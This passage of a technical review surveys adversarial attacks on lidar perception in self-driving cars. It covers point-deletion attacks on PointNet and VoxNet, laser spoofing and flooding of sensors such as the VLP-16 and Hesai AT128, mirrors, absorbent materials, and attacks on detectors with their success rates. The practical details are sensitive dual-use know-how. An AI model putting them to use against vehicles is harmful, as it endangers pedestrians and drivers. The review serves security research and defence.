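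Training on incomplete objects may also help. Every KITTI object lacks its far side and many have gaps, so a network trained on them has to learn to classify objects with points missing. *Adversarial Attacks on LiDAR-Based Tracking Across Road Users* (2024) reports a loosely similar result for trackers, which follow one object from scan to scan. Small shifts of the points did less harm to trackers trained on nuScenes than to those trained on KITTI, and the researchers believe this is because nuScenes is sparser. However, those attacks moved points rather than deleting them, and VoxNet again doesn't fit the explanation, because it trained on the same incomplete objects.

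An explanation specific to PointNet would fit the results better, and one possibility is the size of the critical set. About a quarter of the points on a ModelNet shape are critical, so an attacker who deletes a quarter of the points can remove as many as the original critical set contained. A KITTI object with a few hundred points has fewer points to supply the same 1,024 features, so a larger share of them is probably critical, and deleting a quarter would leave many critical points in place. But sparsity could also hurt the network, because the nearest substitute for a deleted point is further away, so each deletion should change the summary more.

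PointNet may also have tended to predict "car" when the evidence was unclear. Weakening the evidence for a car would then not be enough to change the prediction. This bias would have to be specific to this PointNet, since VoxNet trained on the same mix of classes. If PointNet had this bias, most of the objects that survived the attack would be cars, which a breakdown by class would show.

Finally, if the program padded sparse objects with repeated points, the copies would have protected PointNet from random deletion and kept ISO from identifying critical points. Padding would also explain why only PointNet benefited, since VoxNet doesn't need it. The last row of the KITTI results is mild evidence against this explanation. With seven copies of each point, deleting 95% of the entries at random would still leave at least one copy of 30% of the points. On ModelNet10, PointNet kept 92% of its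 correct objects with only 25% of their points left. On KITTI it kept only 55% at the 95% deletion level, which is easier to explain if the deletions removed nearly all the points.

Someone with the released code could test most of these ideas by counting critical points on KITTI objects and repeating the attack with balanced classes.

### Later attacks on objects from real scans

No later study appears to have tried to fool a classifier by deleting chosen points from objects cut out of KITTI or another road lidar dataset. Researchers have kept working on deletion attacks, but mostly on digital shapes. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) describes a deletion attack that needs no access to the target network. The attack combines 14 measurable properties of the point cloud to predict which points any classifier is likely to depend on.

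Studies that attack classifiers on real data usually use ScanObjectNN, a set of scanned indoor objects in 15 categories with noise, gaps and bits of background. *APC* (2026) proposes a defence and tests eleven attacks, including one that drops points, on ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN. It targets PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, with 1,024 points per object. The ScanObjectNN scans are much denser than most objects in a street scan.

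Attacks that move points give some idea of what changes between digital shapes and real scans. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) compares several of them on both datasets. One, called PF-Attack, used PointNet to design its changes and fooled PointNet itself at nearly the same rate on both. The altered objects then fooled other networks more often when they came from real scans:

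| Network tested | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet (used to design the attack) | 94.0% | 92.9% |
| DGCNN | 24.8% | 40.3% |
| PCT, a Transformer | 23.4% | 45.6% |
| PointMamba | 38.2% | 47.1% |

*Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) also reports that every attack it tests transfers better on real scans, but attributes this to the target networks, which perform poorly on real scans even without an attack. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that real scans make attacks more transferable. The same caution applies to any attack on a KITTI classifier that misclassifies about a quarter of the unaltered objects.

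*Exorcising "Wraith"* (2023) contains the closest later use of objects cut from KITTI. The researchers took labelled pedestrians with fewer than 200 points, inserted them into other scans and used gradients to shift some of their points until a detector detected a vehicle. They tested three detectors this way. Wicker and Kwiatkowska do not report how often ISO caused pedestrians to be classified as vehicles. The 2023 attack also adds an object to the scene and moves its points, whereas ISO removes points from an object already in the scene.

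Work on road scans has largely moved from classifiers to detectors. *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information* (2024) attacks five classifiers on ModelNet40 and three detectors on KITTI, but it tests no classifier on KITTI objects. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026) offer a ready-made tool that can attack lidar software by removing points, among other methods. It ranks points by how strongly the detector's error responds to them, as Zheng and colleagues' method does for classifiers, but it removes them from the whole scan rather than from a single object that a person has already cut out.

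## Which points can be removed from a real lidar scan

Wicker and Kwiatkowska's search could delete any point of an extracted object because the object was a list of coordinates on a computer. On a road, something has to keep the sensor from recording the point. A solid object can block the laser pulse, a mirror can deflect it, and light from another laser can mask its return. Each removes points in its own pattern, usually very different from the one ISO leaves.

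### What a post hides

Suppose a car is 20 metres ahead of KITTI's lidar and a post 0.2 metres wide stands halfway between them. From the sensor, the post spans 0.2/10 = 0.02 radians, or about 1.15°. The lidar takes a measurement every 0.18°, so the post blocks six or seven neighbouring columns of pulses. Without the post, the rear of the car gets about 29 columns of ten points, so the post removes about 65 of 290 points.

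An obstacle of width *a* at distance *e* from the sensor hides a strip of width *ad*/*e* on a surface at distance *d*. Here the strip is 0.4 metres wide, which is 22% of the car's 1.8-metre width. The same post would hide 44% if it were 5 metres from the sensor, and only 11% if it were right next to the car.

The post removes 22% of the car's points, close to the 25% at which ISO made VoxNet misclassify every KITTI object and PointNet misclassify about a third of the objects it had classified correctly. But the post removes points in a single vertical strip and leaves the rest of the car complete. ISO can remove individual points, such as one on the bumper and another on the edge of the roof, without removing their neighbors.

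The post also adds points, because it reflects the pulses it blocks. A post over two metres tall would get roughly 200 points of its own at that distance. ISO doesn't replace the points it deletes. In a real scan, an isolated gap in a car's metal boot would normally mean that the return was too weak to register, since the pulse can't have passed through the metal. A classifier that receives only the points inside the car's box can't check for the post's points, because the post is outside the box. A detector receives those points too.

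Strips are also far easier to test than free deletions. An object with 29 columns and ten rows of points has only 435 possible strips of neighbouring columns and 23,925 possible rectangular patches, but there are about 10⁶⁶ ways to choose 65 of its 290 points freely. A researcher could remove each strip and rectangle in turn, run the classifier, and know for certain which removals change its output, but could not do this for ISO's problem.

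The free search is still useful because a classifier that withstood every deletion of 65 points would also withstand any post that hid 65. But the KITTI results don't establish this robustness for either network. VoxNet failed on every object, though that doesn't show that a post would fool it. PointNet still classified some objects correctly, but ISO may have missed deletions that would have fooled it on those objects.

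The damage from removing a strip of points probably falls between the two results that Wicker and Kwiatkowska measured. Random deletion usually leaves neighbours that can substitute for a missing point. Removing a strip takes out the neighbours too, so it should do more harm than randomly deleting the same number of points.

The post's shadow soon moves, though. If the post stands one metre to the right of the lidar's path and the lidar moves forward at 36 km/h, its shadow on a parked car ahead shifts sideways by a metre in half a second, or five scans. That is more than half the car's width, so if the post causes a wrong answer in one scan, the classifier will be missing mostly different points five scans later.

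### Moving points out of the box

A point removal attack interferes with the lidar itself so that real returns from an object disappear or move. The sensor gets the direction of each measurement from where its laser is pointing, so false light can change only the measured distance. If **u** is the direction of the pulse and *r* the true distance, the attack moves the point *r***u** to *r*′**u**, which is on the same beam but closer to the sensor or farther away.

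Many lidars keep only the strongest return in each direction, so a strong enough false return replaces the true one. If the false return appears to come from behind the object, the point moves from the object to the background. A shift of about a metre is enough to move a point out of a pedestrian's bounding box, but a point on the back of a car seen from behind has to move more than the car's length.

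Hau, Co and colleagues (2021), in *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, simulated this on 3,769 KITTI scans. For each target, their program picked points at random within a 10° sector and moved each of them a random distance backwards along its beam. They then ran two detectors, PointRCNN and Point-GNN, on the altered scans. These are the average precision scores at KITTI's Moderate level:

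| Points moved per object | PointRCNN, car | PointRCNN, pedestrian | PointRCNN, cyclist | Point-GNN, car | Point-GNN, pedestrian | Point-GNN, cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.61 | 54.88 | 56.33 | 88.82 | 70.34 | 64.44 |
| Up to 10 | 65.09 | 42.96 | 39.04 | 78.33 | 70.25 | 64.17 |
| Up to 40 | 54.36 | 35.84 | 24.36 | 62.50 | 55.57 | 36.70 |
| Up to 100 | 40.97 | 28.46 | 15.75 | 43.89 | 39.24 | 16.06 |
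| Up to 200 | 31.05 | 19.02 | 9.43 | 28.01 | 26.64 | 3.66 |

With 200 points, recall for pedestrians and cyclists fell below 25% on both detectors, so they missed more than three quarters of them.

The effect was weaker on nearby objects, mostly because they have more points. The rear of a car 10 metres away has about 1,160 points, so removing 200 takes away about a sixth of them. Removing 200 takes away more than two thirds at 20 metres and all of them at 26 metres. The simulation therefore ranges from a minor loss to complete removal, and the upper budgets remove nearly all the points from most pedestrians and cyclists.

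The first step in the table is more surprising. Ten points are few even for a car 40 metres away, which has about 70, yet they lower PointRCNN's car AP by 13.5 percentage points. Part of this drop may occur because points scattered behind a car lead the detector to draw the box too long or too far back. KITTI's strict overlap rule would then count the car as missed even though the detector found it.

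Choosing points at random is also the weakest strategy an attacker could use. Hau and colleagues expect that choosing them more carefully would do more damage. They cite an earlier attack that used gradients and a genetic algorithm to choose up to 150 points, and it defeated object detection 95% of the time. In other respects the simulation favours the attacker, who knows every target's box and the position of every point in it.

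The limit of 200 points came from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), which reports it as the most points its equipment could reliably add to a scan from a Velodyne VLP-16. That sensor has 16 beams, a quarter as many as the one used for KITTI. Within three years, other researchers had overwritten more than 6,000 points on the same model of sensor.

### Making a sensor discard real returns

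*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that removes points from the scan entirely. Lidars measure poorly at very short range, so the sensor or the driving software usually discards every point closer than a set distance, typically between 5 centimetres and a metre. The attack creates strong false returns within that distance. The sensor keeps these instead of the weaker real returns, and the filter then deletes them, so neither the real nor the false returns reach the detector.

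This leaves a gap with nothing in front of it, so in that respect it is more like ISO's deletions than a post's shadow is. Some lidars can record a second return in each direction, but this did not save the real point on the VLP-16, because the false returns were so strong that the sensor registered nothing else.

Cao and colleagues removed every point in a 45° sector indoors, with the laser 2.5 metres from a VLP-16 lidar. The sensor takes 80 measurements per degree, so they removed about 3,600 points per scan. Removal became unstable beyond 45°. In outdoor tests at distances up to 10 metres, they removed fewer points as the distance increased, and fewer by day than by night.

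They also worked out how wide a sector an attacker would need. They took 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles from KITTI, 6 to 28 metres from the lidar, and widened a simulated gap until it contained all of an object's points. A gap of 8° was enough for pedestrians and 24° for vehicles. Both are well within the width they had achieved indoors, though that was on a sensor with fewer beams than the one used to record KITTI.

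A sector of angle Δθ is 2*d* sin(Δθ/2) wide at distance *d*. At 10 metres, the full 45° sector is 7.7 metres wide, enough to hide a pedestrian, the car beside them and part of the pavement. In one outdoor test, a pedestrian walked past a stationary lidar at a distance of 4 metres, with the laser 8 metres from the sensor. All of the pedestrian's points disappeared when the pedestrian entered the sector and returned about 17 seconds later, when the pedestrian left it.

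Moving the sensor made the attack less reliable, because the laser had to follow it:

| Sensor carried by | Target | All points removed | At least 95% removed | At least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at 0.1 m/s | Pedestrian | 85.4% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Car at about 5 km/h | Traffic cone | 83.6% | 89.1% | 92.7% |

The percentages are success rates at each level of removal. Cao and colleagues attribute the failures to imprecise aiming. Both tests started 5 metres from the target and ran at walking pace or slower, so they provide little evidence about a car in traffic.

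### What happens with newer sensors

Nearly all the early attacks targeted the VLP-16, which went on sale in 2016. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, repeated them on a range of lidar models and found that the VLP-16 was an unusually easy target.

The near-range method works only if the attacker can predict when the sensor will fire in each direction. Most newer lidars vary their timing at random or mark their pulses so that they can identify their own returns. Carmakers wanted these features to stop nearby lidars from interfering with one another, but the features also block the near-range method. Sato and colleagues therefore tried a cruder method that doesn't require knowing the sensor's timing. It floods the sensor with so many pulses that a false return arrives during every measurement.

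| Sensor | Near-range method | Flooding |
|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | 97% over 85° | 78% over 86° |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | 83% over 73° | 72% over 76° |
| Livox Horizon | Not possible | 80% over 82° |
| Intel L515 | Not possible | 91% over 70° |
| Robosense Helios | Not possible | 25% over 103° |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Not possible | 44% over 0.7° |
| Hesai XT32 | Not possible | 2% over 34° |

Each entry gives the share of points removed and the width of the sector. The last three rows are low for different reasons. The Helios has a 70° vertical view, which is much taller than the laser beam could cover, but in the middle of that view the attack worked about as well as on other sensors. The Ouster uses an unusual wavelength that the team's laser couldn't match, so its loss of only 28 points reflects the limits of their equipment more than the strength of the sensor. Only the XT32 resisted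 the attack, by rejecting returns that lacked its mark, and it lost about 113 points, scattered at random.

On the VLP-16, these numbers were much higher than those of Cao and colleagues, especially outdoors. Sato and colleagues suspect that the earlier team's laser beam spread too much. Part of the gap may simply be because Cao and colleagues measured only one side of the laser outdoors, having found that the effect was the same on both sides. That alone would roughly halve their count and explain most of the drop from almost 4,000 points indoors to under 1,800 at 4 metres outdoors, but not the further fall to under 1,000 at 8 metres.

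For simulations, Sato and colleagues describe removal with a simple rule. A point at position **x**, in column *j* of the scan, becomes

ρ**u** with probability *p*ⱼ, and stays at **x** otherwise,

where **u** is again the direction of the beam and ρ is the false distance. For the near-range method ρ is zero. For flooding it is random. They measured *p*ⱼ for each column and found that it was close to 1 in the middle of the sector and fell towards both edges. Within a column, every point has the same chance of being lost, whichever part of the object it belongs to.

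Flooding therefore scatters points rather than deleting them. If the false distances were spread evenly over 100 metres, about 4% of the points, or about 12 of the original 290, would still land inside a four-metre car's box. They would be spread through the box instead of lying on the car's surface. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the remaining data as nearly random noise, with no structure from which to recover the scene. Unlike deletions, stray points can also raise PointNet's pooled features, so no deletion experiment reproduces flooding exactly.

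Flooding doesn't let the attacker choose which points survive, so its nearest equivalent in the KITTI experiments is the random deletion that Wicker and Kwiatkowska used as a baseline. Random deletion lowered PointNet's accuracy only slightly until almost all the points were gone. An attacker who can't choose which points to remove would therefore have to remove almost all of them to do much damage to a similar network's accuracy.

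### Tests at driving speed

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested flooding on a private test road. A person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian who stood 2 metres to the side of the lane. The laser was at the roadside, 10 metres from the pedestrian, and tracked the car automatically from about 110 metres away.

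Sato and colleagues also built a stronger version of the attack for sensors that mark their pulses. It concentrates the interference on the time when the lidar scans the target, which requires rough knowledge of the sensor's rotation but not of each pulse. Ordinary flooding had never removed more than about 20% of the points from the XT32 or from Hesai's AT128, a sensor for production cars. In a sector 20° wide and 16° high, the concentrated version removed 96% of the XT32's points and 100% of the AT128's. They report that at least 95% of the KITTI objects more than 6 metres away would fit into a sector of that size.

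Removal on the XT32 fell to 78% of points over a width of 30° and 38% over 60°, while the AT128 still lost 90% over 60°. In a stationary outdoor test, a detector missed a car 12 metres from the XT32 in 98% of scans for over 15 seconds.

The road tests used ordinary flooding on the Livox Horizon and the concentrated version on the AT128, each with a different detector. Sato and colleagues report how often the attack succeeded and how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack. Subtracting the second figure from 100% gives the share of misses that happened anyway. At 60 km/h, the comparison is:

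| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, missed under attack | Horizon, missed anyway | AT128, missed under attack | AT128, missed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

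Between 10 and 40 metres, the Horizon's detector never missed the pedestrian without an attack, but missed it in at least 85% of scans under attack. Higher speed did not weaken the attack. The flooding removed 97% of the pedestrian's points at 20 to 30 metres and 93% at 10 to 20 metres. Sato and colleagues estimate that fooling the detector completely required removing at least 95%, which is consistent with PointNet's tolerance of random deletion.

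For the AT128, the evidence is good only at longer range. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian as often without the attack as with it, so the 50% success rate shows no effect. In the last 10 metres, it missed the pedestrian less often under attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker results to their equipment, which often failed to pick up the lidar's light and so did not fire. That may be right, but a detector that finds a pedestrian in only half of normal scans is poorly suited to measuring the effect of an attack.

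The critical distance was set at 20 metres because a car needs about that much to brake from 60 km/h. Braking in that distance takes a deceleration of about 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber's system in Tempe allowed, and leaves no time to react. If the software took one second to detect the pedestrian and start braking, the car would need about 37 metres. An attack that stopped working at 40 metres would therefore leave a margin of only about 3 metres.

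None of these cars drove themselves. In a separate test, Sato and colleagues attacked a small vehicle that used a VLP-32c lidar and ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it failed to detect the mock car and drove into it at about 5 km/h. This is the most direct evidence that removing points can cause a collision, although the vehicle was moving slowly and used a basic detector that groups points into clusters.

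The team tested on a flat, straight road and knew the lidar's height in advance, because their equipment could aim only from side to side. They attacked one lidar at a time. They had no access to the sensors that Waymo builds for itself, and they note that such companies may have their own protections. Even with these limits, such tests are rare, and Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing among the main gaps in the 48 studies they reviewed.

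### Whether an attacker can choose single points

ISO depends on choosing exactly which points to delete, and the laser experiments show very little of that control. Sato and colleagues measured their control over false points on seven sensors and could place a chosen pattern only on the VLP-16. False points landed within about 10 centimetres of the intended distance in a single scan, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres from one scan to the next. These errors hardly matter for removal, because the point only has to move off the object.

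The VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, and the attacker's beam is too wide to spoof the return from one without affecting the other, so the attacker can only move points in pairs. An attacker cannot control individual points on the newer sensors because the timing or identifying marks of their pulses are unpredictable. None of these studies tested the HDL-64E, the sensor used to record KITTI.

Scattered deletion may therefore be possible on one older lidar model, the VLP-16, though none of these studies tried it. The VLP-16 is also a poor match for the KITTI experiments because its beams are 2° apart, so the rear of a car 20 metres away gets only about 55 points. The attacker would have to know where those points will fall before the sensor records them, and work out which ones to remove. ISO took about five seconds per object to choose the points on PointNet, with full access to the network.

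For this reason, simulations of laser removal delete whole sectors. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detectors under attack, does this explicitly and contrasts it with random loss of points across the scan.

An attacker needs less precision when they can remove many points. The earliest laser attacks controlled about 10 points, and later ones 60 and then 200, so the choice of points mattered a great deal. An attacker who can erase every point in a 20° sector does not need to know which ones are critical. Sato and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about adding false objects. With thousands of points available, an attacker can draw a complete car and no longer has to exploit a weakness in the detector.

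Such an attack is much easier to notice, however. At 20 metres, a 20° sector is about 7 metres wide, so the attack removes points from the neighbouring lane as well as the target. Selective deletion would matter again if sensors limited an attacker to removing a small number of points, as the XT32 did until researchers found the stronger method.

### Mirrors, dark surfaces and objects on the roof

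An attacker can also remove points without electronics. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) use mirrors to hide real objects and create false ones. A mirror doesn't scatter light back towards the sensor. If it sends the pulse into the sky, there is no return. If the pulse hits a wall and comes back by way of the mirror, the sensor measures the whole path and places the point behind the mirror. A mirror on the back of a car 20 metres away, facing a wall 5 metres from it, would produce points at 25 metres, beyond the far end of a four-metre car. Hau and colleagues simulated the same displacement.

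Materials that absorb infrared light weaken the lidar return. For a surface wider than the beam, the strength of the return is proportional to the surface's reflectivity and falls with the square of the distance, so the maximum range grows with the square root of reflectivity. Velodyne's ranges for bright and dark surfaces roughly fit this rule. Under it, a surface that reflected only 1% of the light would disappear from the scan beyond about 15 metres.

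Surface materials come closer than lasers or posts to removing scattered points. On a car 20 metres away, neighbouring points in KITTI are about 6 centimetres apart horizontally and 15 centimetres vertically. A patch of that size would cover about one point, and several patches could create separate gaps in the scan. But patches are fixed to the car, while the lidar's points land in slightly different places with every scan. At 10 metres, each patch would cover four points. ISO's selection for one scan would not fit the next, so an attacker would need patches that work across many distances and angles.

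The same materials can be laid on the ground. An object normally leaves a gap in the road points behind it, and a mirrored or absorbent sheet can produce a similar gap where there is no object. This changes the surroundings in a detector's input, but it doesn't remove any points from a car or pedestrian, so it would not affect a classifier that works on extracted objects.

Mist and smoke weaken the light that passes through them and also produce returns of their own. *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection* presents lidar recordings of water mist and smoke, along with a program that generates similar clouds for testing detectors. An attacker could release either near a road, but which points disappear would depend on wind and turbulence.

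An attacker can also make a detector miss a car by putting an object on its roof. The object hides almost none of the car's own points, so the detector fails because of the points the object adds. According to Hau and colleagues, Tu and colleagues (2020) designed rooftop shapes that made detectors miss the vehicle underneath 80% of the time. They optimised the shapes with gradients when they had access to the detector and with a genetic algorithm when they did not. Cao and colleagues doubt that such objects are practical, because they have to be built with extreme accuracy.

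## What missing points do to full detectors, tracking and camera fusion

Missing points can make a detector overlook an object, draw its box in the wrong place or choose the wrong class. Wicker and Kwiatkowska's test measures only misclassification, because a human-drawn box already marks where the object is.

Most detectors propose boxes in many places and score each box for every class. They then discard boxes whose best score is below a threshold and, where several boxes overlap, keep the one with the highest score. Because of the threshold, a detector can lose an object more easily than mislabel it. Suppose an intact car scores 0.8 as a car and 0.1 as a truck, and the threshold is 0.3. If missing points lower only the car score, to 0.25, a classifier would still label the object a car, but the detector would discard the box.

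Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found that attacks mainly made detectors miss real objects and did less to create false alarms. A car relabelled as a truck would count as both a missed car and a false truck, and a badly placed box would also count as both a miss and a false alarm, so most of the affected objects probably disappeared. A test on extracted objects can't show this.

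### Deleting chosen points from a whole scan

Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022; journal version 2023) ran an early broad test on KITTI in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, attacking eight detectors on 3,769 scans. Their deletion attack uses gradients to rank the points, much like Zheng and colleagues' attack on classifiers, and deletes the top-ranked ones in ten rounds. The attack is white-box and also uses the human labels. Its budget ranged from 0.1% to 2% of the points in the scan.

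These are the results at 2%, in mean average precision (mAP), the average of the AP scores for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The last column gives the results when the attack chose the points using PDV, one of the eight detectors, instead of the detector under test.

| Detector | mAP before | mAP after | Share kept | Share kept, points chosen with PDV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.6 | 47.3 | 68% | 48% |
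| Voxel-RCNN | 74.4 | 48.2 | 65% | 49% |
| PDV | 75.9 | 36.5 | 48% | 48% |
| PointPillars | 67.2 | 43.8 | 65% | 49% |
| Part-A² | 74.9 | 48.3 | 65% | 49% |
| PV-RCNN | 71.0 | 44.9 | 63% | 51% |
| 3DSSD | 71.5 | 41.3 | 58% | 53% |
| PointRCNN | 72.6 | 49.7 | 68% | 44% |

PDV was the most accurate detector before the attack and the worst after it. Zhang, Hou and Yuan suggest that PDV is vulnerable because it uses the number of points in a box to judge how reliable the box is. The last column suggests another explanation, which is that the attack seems to find the important points better when it uses PDV to choose them. Losing those points hurt every detector about equally, and when the attack used SECOND to choose the points instead, PDV kept 65% of its mAP, much like the others. Each of the other seven detectors lost more when the points were chosen with PDV than when they were chosen with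 the detector itself, so the attack was well short of the worst case for those seven.

The 2% budget is large enough to erase whole objects. A full KITTI scan has about 120,000 points, so 2% is 2,400, and the benchmark has about five labelled objects per scan. If the attack used its whole budget on them, it could delete 480 points from each, more than the 290 on the rear of a car 20 metres away. Detection software for KITTI often keeps only the part of the scan that the camera can see, which would reduce the budget to roughly 600 points, or 120 per object. That is still enough to erase a typical pedestrian at 20 metres. Some of the missed objects may have had no points left.

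The choice of points still matters a great deal. While testing defences, Zhang, Hou and Yuan randomly deleted a further 5% of the points in each attacked scan. The average share of mAP that the detectors kept fell only from 62.3% to 62.0%. Most of the deleted points would have been on roads and buildings, so this is a weaker comparison than randomly deleting points from the object itself, but it shows that the damage doesn't come simply from having fewer points in the scan.

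Gkillas and colleagues used the same ranking for smaller deletions in 2026. They tested two of the detectors on KITTI and on 3,000 simulated scans from CARLA, a driving simulator. The table gives the share of mAP that each kept:

| Points deleted | SECOND, KITTI | PointPillars, KITTI | SECOND, CARLA | PointPillars, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 83% | 80% | 95% | 90% |
| 1.0% | 74% | 62% | 92% | 85% |
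| 1.5% | 68% | 57% | 85% | 80% |

The attack looked much less harmful on simulated scans, so a developer who tested only in a simulator could underestimate it. PointPillars also lost more here at 1.5% than at 2% in the earlier study. Such results evidently depend on the detector's training and setup, and small differences between detectors don't mean much.

### Have newer detectors improved?

Chandorkar and colleagues compared two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, with two newer ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D. They used nuScenes and Waymo Open, not KITTI. Their deletion attack tries to minimise a combined confidence score,

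confidence = √(class probability × estimated IoU),

so it can succeed by weakening the class, the fit of the box or both. On nuScenes, it reduced AP by these proportions:

| Detector | Cars | Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 25.9% | 17.7% |
| CenterPoint | 15.1% | 31.7% |
| PillarNeSt | 24.6% | 41.1% |
| FocalFormer3D | 20.6% | 34.8% |

The newer detectors did no better than the older ones. Three of the four lost more accuracy on people than on cars, as expected, since people have so few points. PointPillars was the exception, but it had less accuracy to lose because its mAP before the attack was only 35.9, compared with 58 to 70.5 for the others.

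AP mixes objects that the attack hid with objects that the detector would have missed anyway. Chandorkar and colleagues therefore also measured how often the attack succeeded on objects that the detector had found in the unaltered scan. They counted a success if the attacked object had the wrong class or a confidence below 0.15. Deletion succeeded on 49% of these objects, averaged over the four detectors, and was usually less successful on those within 20 metres.

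The attacks also affected the boxes of objects that the detectors still classified correctly, degrading their direction more than their size or position. After point deletions, FocalFormer3D's remaining boxes were badly misaligned. A planner uses a car's direction to predict where the car will go next, and an AP score or a count of missed objects can hide this error.

### Attacking sectors instead of points

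An attacker with a laser can't normally pick single points, but may be able to pick a direction. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) divides the view of a target into frustums, here 1°-wide wedges that start at the sensor, to find which ones a detector depends on most. All its tests were digital.

They first used gradients to estimate how much each point contributed to a detection. They then added up the results for thousands of objects on a grid seen from above, producing one map for all cars and another for all pedestrians. The attack lays the map over a target, selects the wedges with the highest values, and either removes the points in them or shifts those points along their beams. The attacker prepares the map in advance and only has to look up the values, which avoids ISO's delay of about five seconds per object.

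The main tests used PointPillars and cars 5 to 8 metres away. On KITTI, attacking 30 chosen wedges hid every car, while random selection needed all 50 in the region around the car. Choosing the wedges therefore reduced the number needed by 40%, a much smaller advantage than on the ModelNet car, where ISO needed 26 deletions and random deletion needed 1,905. Each wedge contains many points, so even a random one includes some that matter. Removing the points and shifting them worked almost equally well.

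You and colleagues also compared the attack, in the form that shifts points, with simulated versions of earlier laser attacks, which they aimed at the centre of the target:

| Target | Wedges attacked | Chosen with the map | Aimed at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, nuScenes | 20 | 96.6% hidden | 73.5% to 78.3% hidden |
| Pedestrians, KITTI | 3 | 97.0% hidden | 73.6% to 74.3% hidden |

With the map, 10 wedges on nuScenes and 15 on KITTI did as well as 20 aimed at the centre. A map made with PointPillars also hid 95% of cars from SECOND, so the attacker needn't know which detector the victim uses. The attack still hid over 94% of cars when its aim was off by as much as researchers have measured on real spoofing equipment.

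Some of these budgets cover most of the target, and for distant cars and pedestrians the attack often covers the whole object. The rear of a car 6.5 metres away spans about 16°, and a pedestrian more than 10 metres away spans less than 3°. In another test, five wedges hid 94.5% of cars about 25 metres away, where the rear of a car is only about 4° wide. The results for nearby cars are therefore better evidence that a detector depends on a few parts of the object.

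The two 2026 studies don't quite agree on which parts of an object matter most. In You and colleagues' maps, the most valuable areas of a nearby car were along the edges of its box, especially the left corner for PointPillars. Chandorkar and colleagues split each object into an inner and an outer region with about equal numbers of points, and found that deleting points from the inner region did more harm. The studies used different distances, attacks and, for the most part, detectors, so both may be right, but a defender can't yet be confident which part of a car needs protecting.

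### Points lost without an attacker

Tests of natural point loss measure how well a detector works under faults and bad conditions that were not designed to fool it. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (2023) introduced KITTI-C, which adds artificial corruptions to KITTI scans and images, and matching versions of nuScenes and Waymo Open. The paper defines 27 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Some thin out the points, either across the scan or only on objects, and others cut out whole patches. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) is a similar benchmark on nuScenes for detectors that combine lidar and camera data.

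Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) report recent results in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*. Their detector, RoboDistill, combines lidar points with image features from a large pretrained vision model. The KITTI-C column gives AP for cars at the Moderate level, and the other columns give mAP on nuScenes-C. All results are averages over the five severities.

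| Points lost | RoboDistill, KITTI-C | CenterPoint, nuScenes-C (lidar only) | RoboDistill, nuScenes-C (lidar only) | RoboDistill, nuScenes-C (lidar and camera) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 59.3 | 65.1 | 70.5 |
| Scan thinned out | 85.3 | 58.6 | 63.8 | 70.2 |
| Patches cut from scan | 84.2 | 56.3 | 63.0 | 70.2 |
| Objects thinned out | 86.0 | 57.6 | 64.3 | 67.5 |
| Patches cut from objects | 78.8 | 48.4 | 63.2 | 68.3 |
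| Part of the field of view lost | Not reported | 20.8 | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Thinning out the objects reduced CenterPoint's mAP by about 3%, and cutting patches from them reduced it by 18%. RoboDistill shows the same pattern on KITTI-C. These results support the expectation that a post, which removes a solid strip of points, does more harm than random deletion, but they don't prove it, because the two corruptions may not remove the same number of points.

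RoboDistill held up better than CenterPoint on nuScenes-C, but it had an advantage because Song and colleagues pretrained its image network on images with the same types of corruption that the benchmark uses. They trained the rest of the detector on clean data.

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on cameras as a backup. Adding a camera improved performance under normal conditions, but when the lidar lost part of its view, the version with a camera did no better than the one without. A camera-only version of RoboDistill scored 53.3 on clean data, and a lidar fault wouldn't affect it, so the combined detector would have done better using only its cameras.

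### ATLAS: removal rates from real equipment

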